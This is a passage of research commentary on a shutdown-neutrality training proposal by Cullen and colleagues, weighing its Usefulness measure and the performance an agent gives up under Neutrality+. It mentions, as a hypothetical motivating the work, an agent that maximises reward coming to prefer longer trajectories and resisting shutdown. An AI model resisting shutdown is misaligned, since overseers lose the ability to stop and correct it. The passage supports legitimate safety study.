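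Cullen and colleagues accept that their Usefulness measure does not capture usefulness in the everyday sense. They defend it by arguing that an agent that maximised coins would have to prefer longer trajectories and might then resist shutdown. They do not expect deployed agents to choose their running time at random. Outside training, every action leaves some chance of each trajectory length, and under Neutrality+ the agent would act like an ordinary maximiser that was certain it could not affect those chances. They plan to test whether such agents are useful in practice.

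This reply removes the coin-flipping but not all of the performance loss. In the speech example, the neutral choice has an expected score of 6.0 when 6.5 was available. Cullen and colleagues built every prompt in that test so that interfering would raise the expected score, so a model that passes gives up some performance each time. A neutral agent also has no reason to ask for extra time, even when it is freely available and would let the agent do much better work. Operators can limit the loss by giving the agent enough time at the start, but for long tasks they may not know how much is enough.
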